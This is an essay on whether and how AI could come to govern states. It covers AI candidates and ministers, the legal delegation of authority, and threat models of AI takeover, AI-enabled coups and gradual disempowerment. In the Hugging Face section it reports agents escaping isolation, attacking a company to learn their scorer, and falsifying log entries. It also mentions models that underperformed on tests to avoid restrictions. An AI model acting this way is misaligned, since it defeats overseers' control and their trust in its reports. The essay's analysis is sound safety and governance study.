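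Voters have not elected this AI leader to any office, and it controls no public power. In many parliamentary systems, though, the leader of the largest party becomes prime minister and has a strong say over who may stand as a candidate. An AI leader of a governing party could therefore have a lot of power without holding public office, but the Path to Rebirth is far from governing.

Al Lily's classification asks what an AI system is responsible for, how voting comes into it, and whether its decisions are binding.

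| AI system | Responsible for | Vote | Binding? | Who holds or would have held the legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda's AI, 2018 | advice on policy and budget | mayoral election, with Matsuda on the ballot | no | Matsuda |
| VIC, 2024 | all of a mayor's decisions | mayoral primary, with Miller on the ballot | only by Miller's promise | Miller |
| AI Steve, 2024 | collecting and summarising proposals | parliamentary election, with Endacott on the ballot | no, volunteers decide | Endacott |
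| Leader Lars, 2022 | the party's programme | none, too few signatures | no | human candidates |
| Path to Rebirth's AI, 2025 | the party's resources | internal contest, which Okumura won | no public decisions | Okumura, within the party |
| Diella, 2025 | all public tenders, as promised | parliament's vote on the whole government | no | the prime minister and contracting authorities |

The systems differ most in what they were responsible for, which their titles don't reliably show. No one can identify a decision the AI minister has made, while VIC, the chatbot that Wyoming would not have accepted as a candidate, was meant to make all of a mayor's decisions. No system has a plain "yes" in the table's column on binding decisions. VIC comes closest, but only because one man promised to obey it.

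The classification doesn't cover who controls the system, which may matter more than the voting. During the 2024 campaigns, OpenAI said it had acted against VIC and AI Steve for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If VIC had become the effective mayor of Cheyenne, OpenAI could have disabled it or changed its output with an update, without voters' consent. Any mayor who depends on one company's chatbot gives that company this kind of power, which a human adviser's former employer would not have.

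### Who may hold office

Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, meaning someone entitled to vote, and that VIC, an AI system, wasn't one. The local authorities avoided the problem by treating Miller, who was entitled to vote, as the candidate.

Most countries have similar rules. A member of the British House of Commons must be at least 18 and a citizen of Britain, Ireland or certain Commonwealth countries. A Japanese mayor must be a Japanese national aged 25 or over. Under Albania's constitution, anyone eligible to be a member of parliament can be a minister, and members of parliament must be adult citizens. Lawmakers wrote these rules to exclude children and foreigners, and assumed that candidates would be human.

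Several American states have recently denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies from recognising AI, land, lakes, plants, animals or the weather as legal persons, which suggests that lawmakers were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or managing companies.

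These laws matter for property, contracts and lawsuits, but they add little to the bar on holding office. A company is already a legal person and still can't become mayor, because it isn't a citizen or an elector. If Utah repealed its law and gave AI systems the same status as companies, they would still be ineligible. A legislature that wanted an AI minister would have to change the eligibility rules, and in Albania or for the American presidency that means amending the constitution.

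The laws also can't stop software from using someone else's legal status. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the owners of a limited liability company could write its operating agreement to let an algorithm make the company's decisions. The company would then own property and sign contracts in its own name, and no state would have to recognise the algorithm as a person. Miller's plan used the same idea, but the software would have relied on his legal status instead of a company's.

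### Elected people who bind themselves to a chatbot

Miller was eligible to become mayor, and his promise to obey VIC didn't change that, because eligibility rules apply to the person on the ballot, not to the source of that person's opinions. A candidate who promises to obey a chatbot therefore avoids those rules at the election itself.

After the election, whether a politician can be made to follow the chatbot, or stopped from following it, depends on the office. Members of parliament are usually free to vote as they like. Germany's constitution makes them subject only to their conscience, and Albania's frees them from any binding mandate. So nobody could sue a member for ignoring the chatbot. It would also be hard to stop a member from following it, because courts don't normally examine why someone voted for a bill.

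Demoex, a small party in the Swedish municipality of Vallentuna, set a precedent without AI. It won a council seat in 2002 on the promise that its councillor would vote as people decided in online polls, and it kept the seat for more than a decade. The arrangement depended on the councillors choosing to honour it, which is also why it was lawful. Replacing the poll with a chatbot might not change the legal position, although it would matter greatly for democracy.

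Mayors and ministers have less freedom, at least when they decide individual cases. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel on good English farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, but the agriculture minister had in effect made it.

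A mayor who campaigned on letting a chatbot decide every permit application would invite the same challenge, and his promise would be strong evidence against him. A mayor who slipped into the same arrangement without announcing it would be much harder to challenge, because the chatbot could write plausible reasons for each decision and a court would have to find out whether he had given them any thought.

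A chatbot would still be far from governing if one politician always followed its advice. It would control one of 650 votes in the House of Commons, or a mayor's share of the decisions in a city of 65,000. The politician could also stop following it at any time, for instance if its advice became unpopular. But a whole party could promise to follow an AI system. If 71 of Albania's 140 members of parliament voted as the system recommended, and the ministers they supported also followed its recommendations, it would effectively determine the laws and the budget. Albania would not need to amend its constitution, because every office would still have an eligible human holder.

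## Governments that hand over authority by choice

A party that promised to follow an AI system could put the arrangement into law once it had a majority. The system's decisions would then take effect without the party's members having to vote as it recommended. The members would have ceded authority, which means giving up the decision itself and not only the work of preparing it.

A government that has handed authority to an AI, rather than using it as a tool, can't change a result it dislikes without first taking that authority back. A town council that has a model draft its café permits can change the closing time for outdoor tables in any of them. If the council has resolved that the model's permits are final, it must first repeal the resolution, and until then a nine o'clock closing time stands even if every councillor thinks it absurd. A council can also keep the right to change permits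 and never use it. The model may then be the effective decision-maker, but the council did not choose to make it one. This kind of drift is part of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their work.

Albania promised to hand decisions on public tenders to Diella, an AI system, but hasn't done so. The best precedents therefore involve people, mainly the independent central banks and regulators to which legislatures have given real power.

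### Four legal forms

In the weakest form of handover, a minister instructs officials to issue whatever the system decides. The minister or a successor can quickly withdraw the instruction. A court may also quash the decisions because the law gave the power to someone else, as the High Court did in the English gravel case.

A statute is stronger because a minister can't withdraw it alone, although an ordinary majority in parliament can repeal it. In *Regulating by Robot*, a study of machine learning in American agencies, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) describe two ways to delegate decisions to algorithms. Congress could expressly let an agency do so, or an agency head could start relying on an algorithm to exercise existing powers. They expect the second to be more common, since nobody wrote the current statutes with algorithms in mind.

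A constitutional amendment would survive most changes of government. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states must ratify an amendment, and repealing one takes another amendment. Thirteen states could therefore keep an AI system in power against the wishes of the other 37.

The strongest form is a grant of authority that a government designs to be hard to repeal. The European Central Bank gets its independence from a treaty that the EU's member states can change only if all 27 agree. A state could similarly promise other states that it would keep its AI system in place, or sign a contract with a ruinous exit fee.

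### What central banks and regulators show

Politicians facing an election are tempted to stimulate the economy and leave the inflation for later, so many legislatures have given the decision on interest rates to unelected officials. The legislatures usually keep a way to take back control. In Britain the Bank of England sets the rate, but since 1998 the Treasury has had a legal power, which it has never used, to give the Bank directions in extreme economic circumstances.

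Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why legislators can oversee a central bank that knows more than they do. They can compare inflation with the target, question the governor with help from their own economists, and eventually replace the leadership. If the bank is secretive, tough questions and new appointments can partly compensate. Rost argues that with an AI system far more capable than its overseers, all these checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. Rost mainly considers the extreme case of a superintelligent system, but a small parliament with no experts of its own could have much the same trouble with an ordinary model.

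Rost also sees no equivalent to replacing the leadership when the decision-maker isn't a person. That seems hasty, since a government could switch to another model, perhaps faster than it could find a new governor. It would be harder to know whether the new model makes better decisions.

American law on independent regulators changed sharply on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them anyway, saying that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices held that the protection was unconstitutional, because the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his executive power.

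The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. It voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while her lawsuit continues, on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her a proper chance to respond to his accusations. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's view that only Congress can end the governors' protection from being fired without cause. But presidents can still fire governors if they establish a legal cause more carefully than Trump did, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026).

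Under the reasoning in *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't give the commission's powers to an AI system and forbid the president to switch it off. This is a guess, because the Court was writing about human officers. Even if it is correct, the president would be free to intervene but not required to. A president who liked the system's decisions, or feared what would happen without it, could leave it running for years.

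### Possessing a power and exercising it

There is a good case that a parliament still governs a field it has delegated if it can repeal the grant. Every decision stands only because parliament allows it, and voters know whom to blame. The people who hold the delegated power know that parliament can take it back, so they avoid decisions that would provoke it. A parliament that has delegated control of interest rates, for example, can influence them for decades without voting on them.

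The case against is that being able to stop a decision doesn't amount to making it. A parliament that last discussed interest rates ten years ago didn't choose this month's rate. If the power to stop it were enough, voters would also have set the rate, since they could have elected a parliament that abolished the central bank.

A state has government by AI if AI exercises the state's powers, even if its parliament still holds them all. Whether people could end that government depends on which powers they still hold.

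The argument about anticipation is the hardest to settle, and it may not carry over to AI. A central banker cares about reputation and reappointment, but an AI system responds to the threat of repeal only if its training or instructions lead it to. It might then avoid repeal either by deciding well or by hiding bad results. One could test for the useful kind of response by telling the system that an election had changed parliament's majority, without changing its instructions, and checking whether its decisions moved towards what the new majority wanted.

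### A tax authority ten years later

The legal right to take back a delegated power is of little use if people can't exercise it in practice. That practical ability, revocability, depends on whether there are still people who can do the work, whether anyone can replace the system, and whether anyone dares to use the right of repeal.

Suppose a country has six million taxpayers, and its 2,000 tax officers handle the 300,000 returns a year that call for judgement, or 150 each. Parliament passes a statute giving these decisions to an AI system, and the tax authority dismisses the officers. Ten years later a new majority wants the power back, and drafting the repeal takes a week.

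Perhaps 300 of the old officers are willing to return, and the tax law they know is ten years out of date. If a beginner needs three years of training and an experienced officer can teach four at a time, the authority will have 1,500 officers after three years and 2,000 after six. The AI system would have to keep deciding most cases in the meantime, so parliament couldn't safely repeal the statute at once, and six years is longer than most parliamentary terms.

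Buying a rival's system would be quicker, but it would give the power to another machine instead of returning it to people. Switching might also be difficult. If the authority tested the rival system on last year's returns and got a different bill for 8% of taxpayers, or 480,000 people, no one at the authority could say which system was right. Parliament may also have passed tax rules in those ten years that are too complicated to apply by hand.

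Then someone has to take the risk. If the change cost 3% of a tax revenue of 100 billion, the finance minister would have to find 3 billion and explain the loss. No minister would lose their job for leaving the system alone. Trump was unusually willing to confront the central bank. According to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s unprecedented bid to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026), his attempt to fire Cook, together with a criminal investigation of the bank's then chair that his administration later dropped, was the biggest challenge to the bank's independence since its founding. Even then, he was only trying to replace the people who set interest rates, which is much easier than taking over their work.

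The tax authority could have made repeal easier by keeping some officers. A statute reserving a random fifth of the difficult cases for people would have kept 400 officers working on 60,000 cases a year. They would know the current law, and the authority could compare their decisions with the system's. They could also train the other 1,600 officers in three years instead of six. But the arrangement might not last, because a finance minister looking for savings could cut 400 salaries for work that the system does almost for free.

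Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the better a system performs, the less any official can second-guess it, so each improvement makes it more tempting to defer. They also object that systems built into benefits or policing create dependencies that later generations never agreed to and can't easily reverse.

The legal form of a grant of authority has little effect on how easily a government can reverse it. A minister's instruction is legally the easiest grant to withdraw, but if it leads an office to dismiss its trained staff, the government may find it harder to undo than a constitutional amendment that kept them.

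### What administrative law allows

American courts almost never stop Congress from giving power away. The Supreme Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that 2025 case, the Court let the federal communications regulator rely on a private administrator for a fund that telecoms companies must pay into. This was lawful because the regulator kept the final say over the contribution rates, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*.

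If courts treated an AI system like that administrator, an agency could let it work out nearly everything as long as an official made the final decision. That decision can be a weak check on the system, as in the benefits office with 400 files a day.

Other limits apply after Congress has delegated a power. An agency that makes a binding rule must give its true reasons, and it generally has to publish its plan and consider the public's comments. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, so an agency can't settle for itself whether software may exercise a power that Congress gave to "the Secretary".

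Caputo, in the 2025 paper on delegating AI governance to AIs, argues that relying on those who know more isn't always a mistake, since Congress couldn't do the agencies' work itself without ceasing to be a representative legislature. Caputo suggests that people could also delegate to AI systems for limited purposes, if the systems had to give reasons and respond to public comments. In one example, an AI system works out when a developer should have to test a new model comprehensively, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposed threshold. Because that person still makes the decision, this is closer to using a tool than to ceding authority, provided the person can tell a good threshold from a bad one.

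Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and says that administrative law fits AI badly in many places. For example, a duty to give reasons changes what agency officials do partly because they fear lawsuits, embarrassment and dismissal, whereas a model can very easily produce reasons for any decision.

A later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), proposes rules for AI. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule a system applies, the agency would need a new public procedure, as the town would if retraining changed the standard its café model applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. These seem like good ideas, but the audits need people who understand the work. If a second AI system does the auditing, as Engin and colleagues argue, the chain of authorisation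 gets longer without ending in a person.

### The argument of "Regulating by Robot"

Coglianese and Lehr go further than Caputo and conclude that American law could accommodate rules chosen by machines. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates authority, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the "public interest". A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a formula for what it should maximise, so its goal is more precise than many that courts have already approved.

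Coglianese and Lehr also consider whether officials can properly delegate power to a machine. They argue that courts dislike delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, whereas officials set an algorithm's goal. Officials can also reject the algorithm's choice, change its goal or shut it down. They compare the algorithm to a thermometer that food regulators use to decide how cold to keep fish. An agency head who relies on an algorithm does not permanently give up authority, because she can overrule it as she can a subordinate.

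The step about precision is weaker than it looks. Robodebt's formula was precise but wrong. A language model also isn't built to maximise the goal of a particular statute. An agency instructs it in words, which may be no clearer than "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr assumed that people would write the possible rules and the algorithm would only choose among them, but the US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini write most of the text of its rules.

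The thermometer comparison works only when people agree on what the instrument should measure. If two models give different answers about what counts as an "unreasonable disturbance", both answers may be reasonable, whereas two different readings of a fish's temperature can't both be right.

Their point about control is more serious, but they concede that when decisions come very fast, officials may be able to intervene only afterwards. Rost replies more generally that a formal power to override isn't enough if nobody can use it in practice. The tax authority could have switched the system off at any time in those ten years, but it would then have had no one to assess the difficult returns.

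The right comparison, though, is with human officials, whose well-documented errors and biases have at times led to major tragedies, as Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration*. Engin and colleagues accept that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. Their remaining objection, that no one answers for the algorithm's decisions as an official would, is mainly moral.

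Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that the US Constitution is a low barrier, although *Loper Bright* has made the question of statutory authority harder than it was in 2017. They never claimed that legality settles the matter, and their short summary of the article (Coglianese and Lehr 2017) adds that officials should keep ways to engage with the public empathically, which would require keeping some officials.

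### Why a government might want to

Albania said its motive was to fight corruption. Officials in many countries sell decisions, and software has no use for a bribe, although Rost cites research on how trained models can develop goals that differ from the ones they were trained on. But handing decisions to software doesn't necessarily end corruption, because people still choose the system's criteria, as they do with Diella. A country where 500 officials can each sell a contract might become one where five people control the criteria for every contract. Five people are easier to watch, but bribing one of them could affect far more contracts. The government also needs honest and competent people to watch them, and a corrupt government has too few.

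Slow rulemaking is a good reason to use AI for the work behind a decision, but a much weaker reason to let AI make the decision. Caputo's later article describes how American regulators took three years to change one number in the standard for fine-particle air pollution, received 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble. Businesses meanwhile use algorithms to act faster, and Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies must keep pace. But five people spending two minutes on each comment could have read all 700,000 within the three years. Caputo attributes the delay to scientific disputes and to procedures that have accumulated under pressure from lawsuits, and a government could simplify those procedures while still having a person choose the number.

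Speed is a reason to hand a decision to AI when human approval causes the delay, as in defence against a fast cyberattack. A government can also create such a delay by dismissing its experts. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the federal government was cutting its expert workforce, as Caputo points out. If ten experts have to approve what a hundred used to, their approval will look like the cause of the delay.

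Competition between states could lead a government to cede authority to AI even if it doubted that AI governs well. Fear of losing companies to a neighbour with instant permits would be enough. Similarly, dozens of countries made their central banks more independent in the 1990s, partly to reassure foreign investors. Rost describes how legislatures that see a system do well in one field might lawfully give it authority over another, until they have little left to decide, even though each step had democratic approval.

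But those countries were copying an arrangement with a track record, and the ones that waited lost little. A government could likewise wait to see whether instant permits lead to collapsed buildings in a neighbouring country. It would also have to consider who supplies the system because, as Engin and colleagues note, states increasingly have to choose which great power's data and computing infrastructure to depend on. A state that ceded its tax decisions to a model that a rival's company could alter would weaken its competitive position.

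Only the wish to make a credible commitment gives a government reason to make the grant of authority hard to take back. Politicians break promises when it benefits them. Investors and workers expect this, and lenders charge more because of it. A government can therefore gain by giving the decision to someone who will keep the promise. An AI system with fixed instructions might seem ideal, since it never has to win an election.

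The Bank of England is credible even though the Treasury can override it, so a commitment can work without being irrevocable. Software that sets interest rates could be less credible than a person. A central bank governor under pressure can resign in public, but a ministry could retrain a model overnight, and outsiders might notice only a slightly lower interest rate. To prevent that, someone other than the government would have to control the model, and the government would then have given its power to that person or company.

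A time limit could let a government commit to handing over authority and still take it back later. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for six months at most, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that the limit held because a dictator lived among people who could punish him for staying in office. Parliament could similarly let an AI system's authority lapse every five years unless members voted to renew it. But in the tax authority's tenth year, Parliament would almost certainly vote to renew because the authority would have no officers left.

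## Takeover by AI, coups that use AI, and gradual loss of control

Parliament chose by vote to give the difficult tax returns to an AI system. Control of a state could also pass without a vote. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against the will of the people who held it. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize control with the help of AI systems that obey them. In gradual disempowerment, people lose control slowly, without anyone seizing it.

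Researchers often discuss these scenarios as "loss of control", a broader idea than government by AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it, whether people passively ceded control or the systems actively undermined it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. For example, an AI system that wrecked a country's payment and telephone networks could leave the cabinet powerless without making any governmental decisions itself, in which case nobody would be governing.

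### The argument for AI takeover

The argument has four premises: an AI system becomes capable enough to take control of a state, it pursues goals that differ from its operators', it gets an opportunity, and people fail to correct it in time.

A system capable of a takeover would have to carry out long plans, hide what it was doing and keep running while people tried to shut it down. The main objection is that no current system can do this, but the premise is about future systems. The Singapore Consensus accepts that today's capabilities are insufficient, although evidence for several of the component abilities is growing. A better objection is that a takeover needs all these abilities at once, for months, against engineers and soldiers trying to stop it, so success at one of them in a laboratory is weak evidence that a system could take over. The capability needed also depends on the state.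 A small country whose ministries already ran on AI agents would be much easier to take over than one where people still did the work.

The premise about goals starts from training, in which developers reward behaviour that looks right and the system may learn something else. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A mistake like this becomes dangerous only when combined with what theorists call instrumental convergence: a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

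Critics usually object that the case for AI takeover risk is mostly theoretical. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that matter for a takeover, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without human help, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, how much of the property it covered, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

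The reviewers concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it is unclear whether the models were deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal or repeating a pattern that an artificial prompt invited. The two studies of replication have conflicting results. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to hold in real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, yet the evidence was still weak.

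But the review covers models released up to mid-2025, and better research may not be able to fill the gap. The most realistic test of whether an AI system would seize power is to give it a real chance, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues recognise that the evidence on the most dangerous abilities might therefore stay weak even if the danger were real.

People have the most direct control over the premise of opportunity, because they decide which systems an AI agent can reach and what it may do there. A government could refuse to let agents move money or command weapons, but an Emirati minister assessed partly on fast adoption has a reason not to refuse. The Singapore Consensus also mentions that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

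Sceptics' best reply may be that a takeover takes many steps, and people need to notice only one to start resisting. This assumes that they can trust what they see. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. People who notice a problem also need a way to do the work without AI, which a tax authority without officers does not have.

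Someone could find each of the four premises likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. That would still be alarming for an event this severe. Because the probabilities multiply, two careful people who differ a little on each premise can reach very different estimates for the conclusion.

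A successful takeover would be the clearest case of government by AI if the systems then governed the country. But a system might take control of only the power stations and the army's computers, and leave schools, courts and pensions to ministers. That would not meet the definition of government by AI, although ministers who governed only what the system left to them would hardly be in control of the country.

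### What happened at Hugging Face

Evidence also comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

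Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how that program worked. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Much of the effort was wasted on getting around a check that OpenAI had apparently never installed.

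This supports the premise about opportunity, since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but failed. It also gives some support to the premise about goals, because the agents went far beyond what OpenAI had authorised to get a passing score. On correction, METR found that the agents had falsified entries, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A government that plans to audit its agents through their logs, as the Emirati government does with its "control tower", would have to protect those logs from the agents.

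The incident is much weaker evidence of any drive for power. OpenAI had assigned these agents to hack, and METR describes their aim as passing a test. Breaking into a company for a few days also falls far short of running a ministry. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still called it a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay giving her personal view. A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and found communication and concealment useful for it. That may well be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because the argument that AI could take over requires only that power be useful for whatever a system is doing, not that the system want power for its own sake.

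METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to ask whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. The answer matters because a fault in one company's training is easier to fix than a tendency of capable agents in general.

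### Coups with fewer people

A coup normally needs many people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader can replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey.

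The loyalty of those systems could be open, for example if a president ordered military AI to answer to him alone, or secret, if someone at the developer trained it into systems that the government then bought. A small group could also gain a large advantage through sole access to the most capable systems, and use them for planning that would once have required a general staff.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario published in October 2025, describes a secret takeover. In the summer of 2027, the head of the leading American AI company has its systems trained to serve him. The government soon creates a committee to oversee the company, but the systems are already loyal to him and pass that loyalty on to their successors. He never has to use force, and the president keeps the title and ceremonial duties. Chinese diplomats negotiate with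 the company head before they meet the president.

Members of the project put the chance that a company head will use AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, if AI takeover doesn't happen first. If the chance of AI takeover were 30%, the overall chance of such a dictatorship would be 1.4% to 14%. These are one small team's guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest. They also seem to concern a dictator of the whole world, so they leave out a president or general who uses AI to seize a single small state, which might well be easier.

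*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes that one company is far ahead and that its head wants power. It also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has. AI Futures Project admits that the last two assumptions fit together badly, since a developer who can't inspect a system's goals would struggle to know whether the training worked. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site where a copy was posted, doubted that subtle manipulation of politics and social media could raise the odds of such a dictatorship more than tenfold, so odds of one in a thousand would rise to one in a hundred at most. The reader called this a low-confidence guess.

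Suppose a coup of this sort succeeds, and the dictator decides to close the universities. His AI systems predict that this will damage the economy and advise against it. He insists, and AI agents write the decree, dismiss the professors and lock the buildings. The dictator made that decision, not the AI, because the universities would have stayed open if he had taken the advice. He governs the state through AI, much as a king once governed through clerks and soldiers who could not easily refuse him.

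A dictator could also stop governing while still able to govern. The invented state makes 2,100 regulations and statutes a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 1,050 hours, or about 26 working weeks, and many dictators wouldn't want to spend that long on it. If he told the systems only to keep him rich and safe, and they chose the taxes, the planning law and the budget as they judged best, AI would be making most governmental decisions. But after the same coup, the systems might instead write what he would have written himself, and rewrite it when he changed his mind, in which case his judgement would still settle the outcome.

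The AI Futures Project points out that a dictator with loyal AI looks much the same from outside as one whom an AI system is using until it no longer needs him, and hopes that this will deter people from trying to seize power with AI. The dictator himself may find out whether the AI is loyal only when he orders something that conflicts with its own goals. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that an attempted coup would make AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI with seizing power and can't easily use people to check it.

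### A state that stops needing its citizens

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that AI systems could become so ingrained in society that people have to rely on them without understanding what they do. He said society could then drift in a strange direction even if no one acted with malice. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he offered reassurance about misuse and rogue AI but not about this danger.

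Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that a state serves its citizens partly because they vote and partly because it can't function without them. Citizens do the work that produces tax revenue, serve in the police and army, and staff offices and courts. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security service, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect citizens more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

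AI could weaken each of these ties. If a state raised 80 billion of its 100 billion annual budget from taxes on wages and workers' purchases, a general strike that stopped this income for a month would cost the treasury 6.7 billion. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes and only 15 billion still depended on workers, the same strike would cost 1.25 billion, and the government could probably ignore it. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would similarly reduce the number of soldiers and police officers who could stop a crackdown by refusing to take part. AI that drafts and interprets laws could make them so complicated that people need AI to find out what they must do.

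Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states and the promise of a cheaper, more obedient civil service to be enough to bring about this outcome, even if no government wants it. The result could be pleasant at first, with less crime and better services. People would still vote and politicians would still hold office, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

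The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on taxing its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens, partly to keep them content. The parallel is therefore better evidence that citizens could lose influence than that they could lose income.

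The revenue from the proposed tax would also have to be spent carefully. The state could use it to support people who had lost their jobs, but the money would come from AI, so the state would depend less and less on its citizens unless the tax also slowed AI's replacement of workers. The paper's advice to pass such a law early therefore makes sense, because citizens could secure a claim to the money while they still had bargaining power.

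Norway found oil and remained a democracy, which seems to count against the argument. It had strong institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that what a state is like beforehand matters a great deal. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them as soldiers and officials. No oil state has replaced people in all three roles, so we can't learn much from Norway or Saudi Arabia about where a state that did so would end up.

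In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, each loss of influence leads to another, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is hard to reconcile with history, in which people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed how they used them. People also act on their expectations, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Fear of AI rule could therefore cause strikes, bans or violent conflict well before AI was able to rule.

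This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. Their answer is that the institutions people would use to stop it are under the same pressure. A parliament could tax or restrict AI companies, but the companies would have more money than before to spend on influencing parliament and public opinion. They also argue that the links between the economy, the state and culture have no built-in tendency to protect people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

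The tobacco example supports both sides, since governments in many countries did eventually restrict smoking. People also stopped Robodebt and brought down a Dutch cabinet over childcare benefits, though years late in both cases. The delay did not prevent those corrections because the state still needed its citizens and officials. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument is convincing only if resistance comes after AI has taken over most of the work and the use of force. Neither paper can show whether it would come before or after that point.

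Gradual disempowerment could lead to oligarchy rather than government by AI. A state that no longer needed its citizens could ignore them while a few wealthy people decided the budget themselves. It would become government by AI only when those people also stopped making most decisions.

### The ruler whose orders go nowhere

In a hypothetical country, a human ruler lives in the palace, signs the laws and appears on television, but nobody carries out an order he gives against the AI system's advice. Of the 1,000 orders he gives in a typical year, 990 agree with the advice and take effect. The ten that fail are more informative about his power, just as the wrong recommendations were more informative in the benefits office. A journalist who only counted orders would find that 99% took effect and might call him one of the most powerful rulers in the world.

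They don't settle the matter, though, because the description leaves open what happens when the system advises something and the ruler does nothing.

| | The ruler orders it | The ruler doesn't order it |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises it | it happens | unknown |
| The system advises against it | it doesn't happen | it doesn't happen |

If the system's advice takes effect without his order, the system is the effective decision-maker. This is government by AI as long as the advice covers the budget, most rules and most discretionary cases. If nothing happens without his order, he can still refuse a budget and wait for another. The two then share power, as a president with a veto shares it with the legislature that writes the bills. But he could lose most of his share without any change to the arrangement, because he will probably sign the system's budget if the only alternative is no budget.

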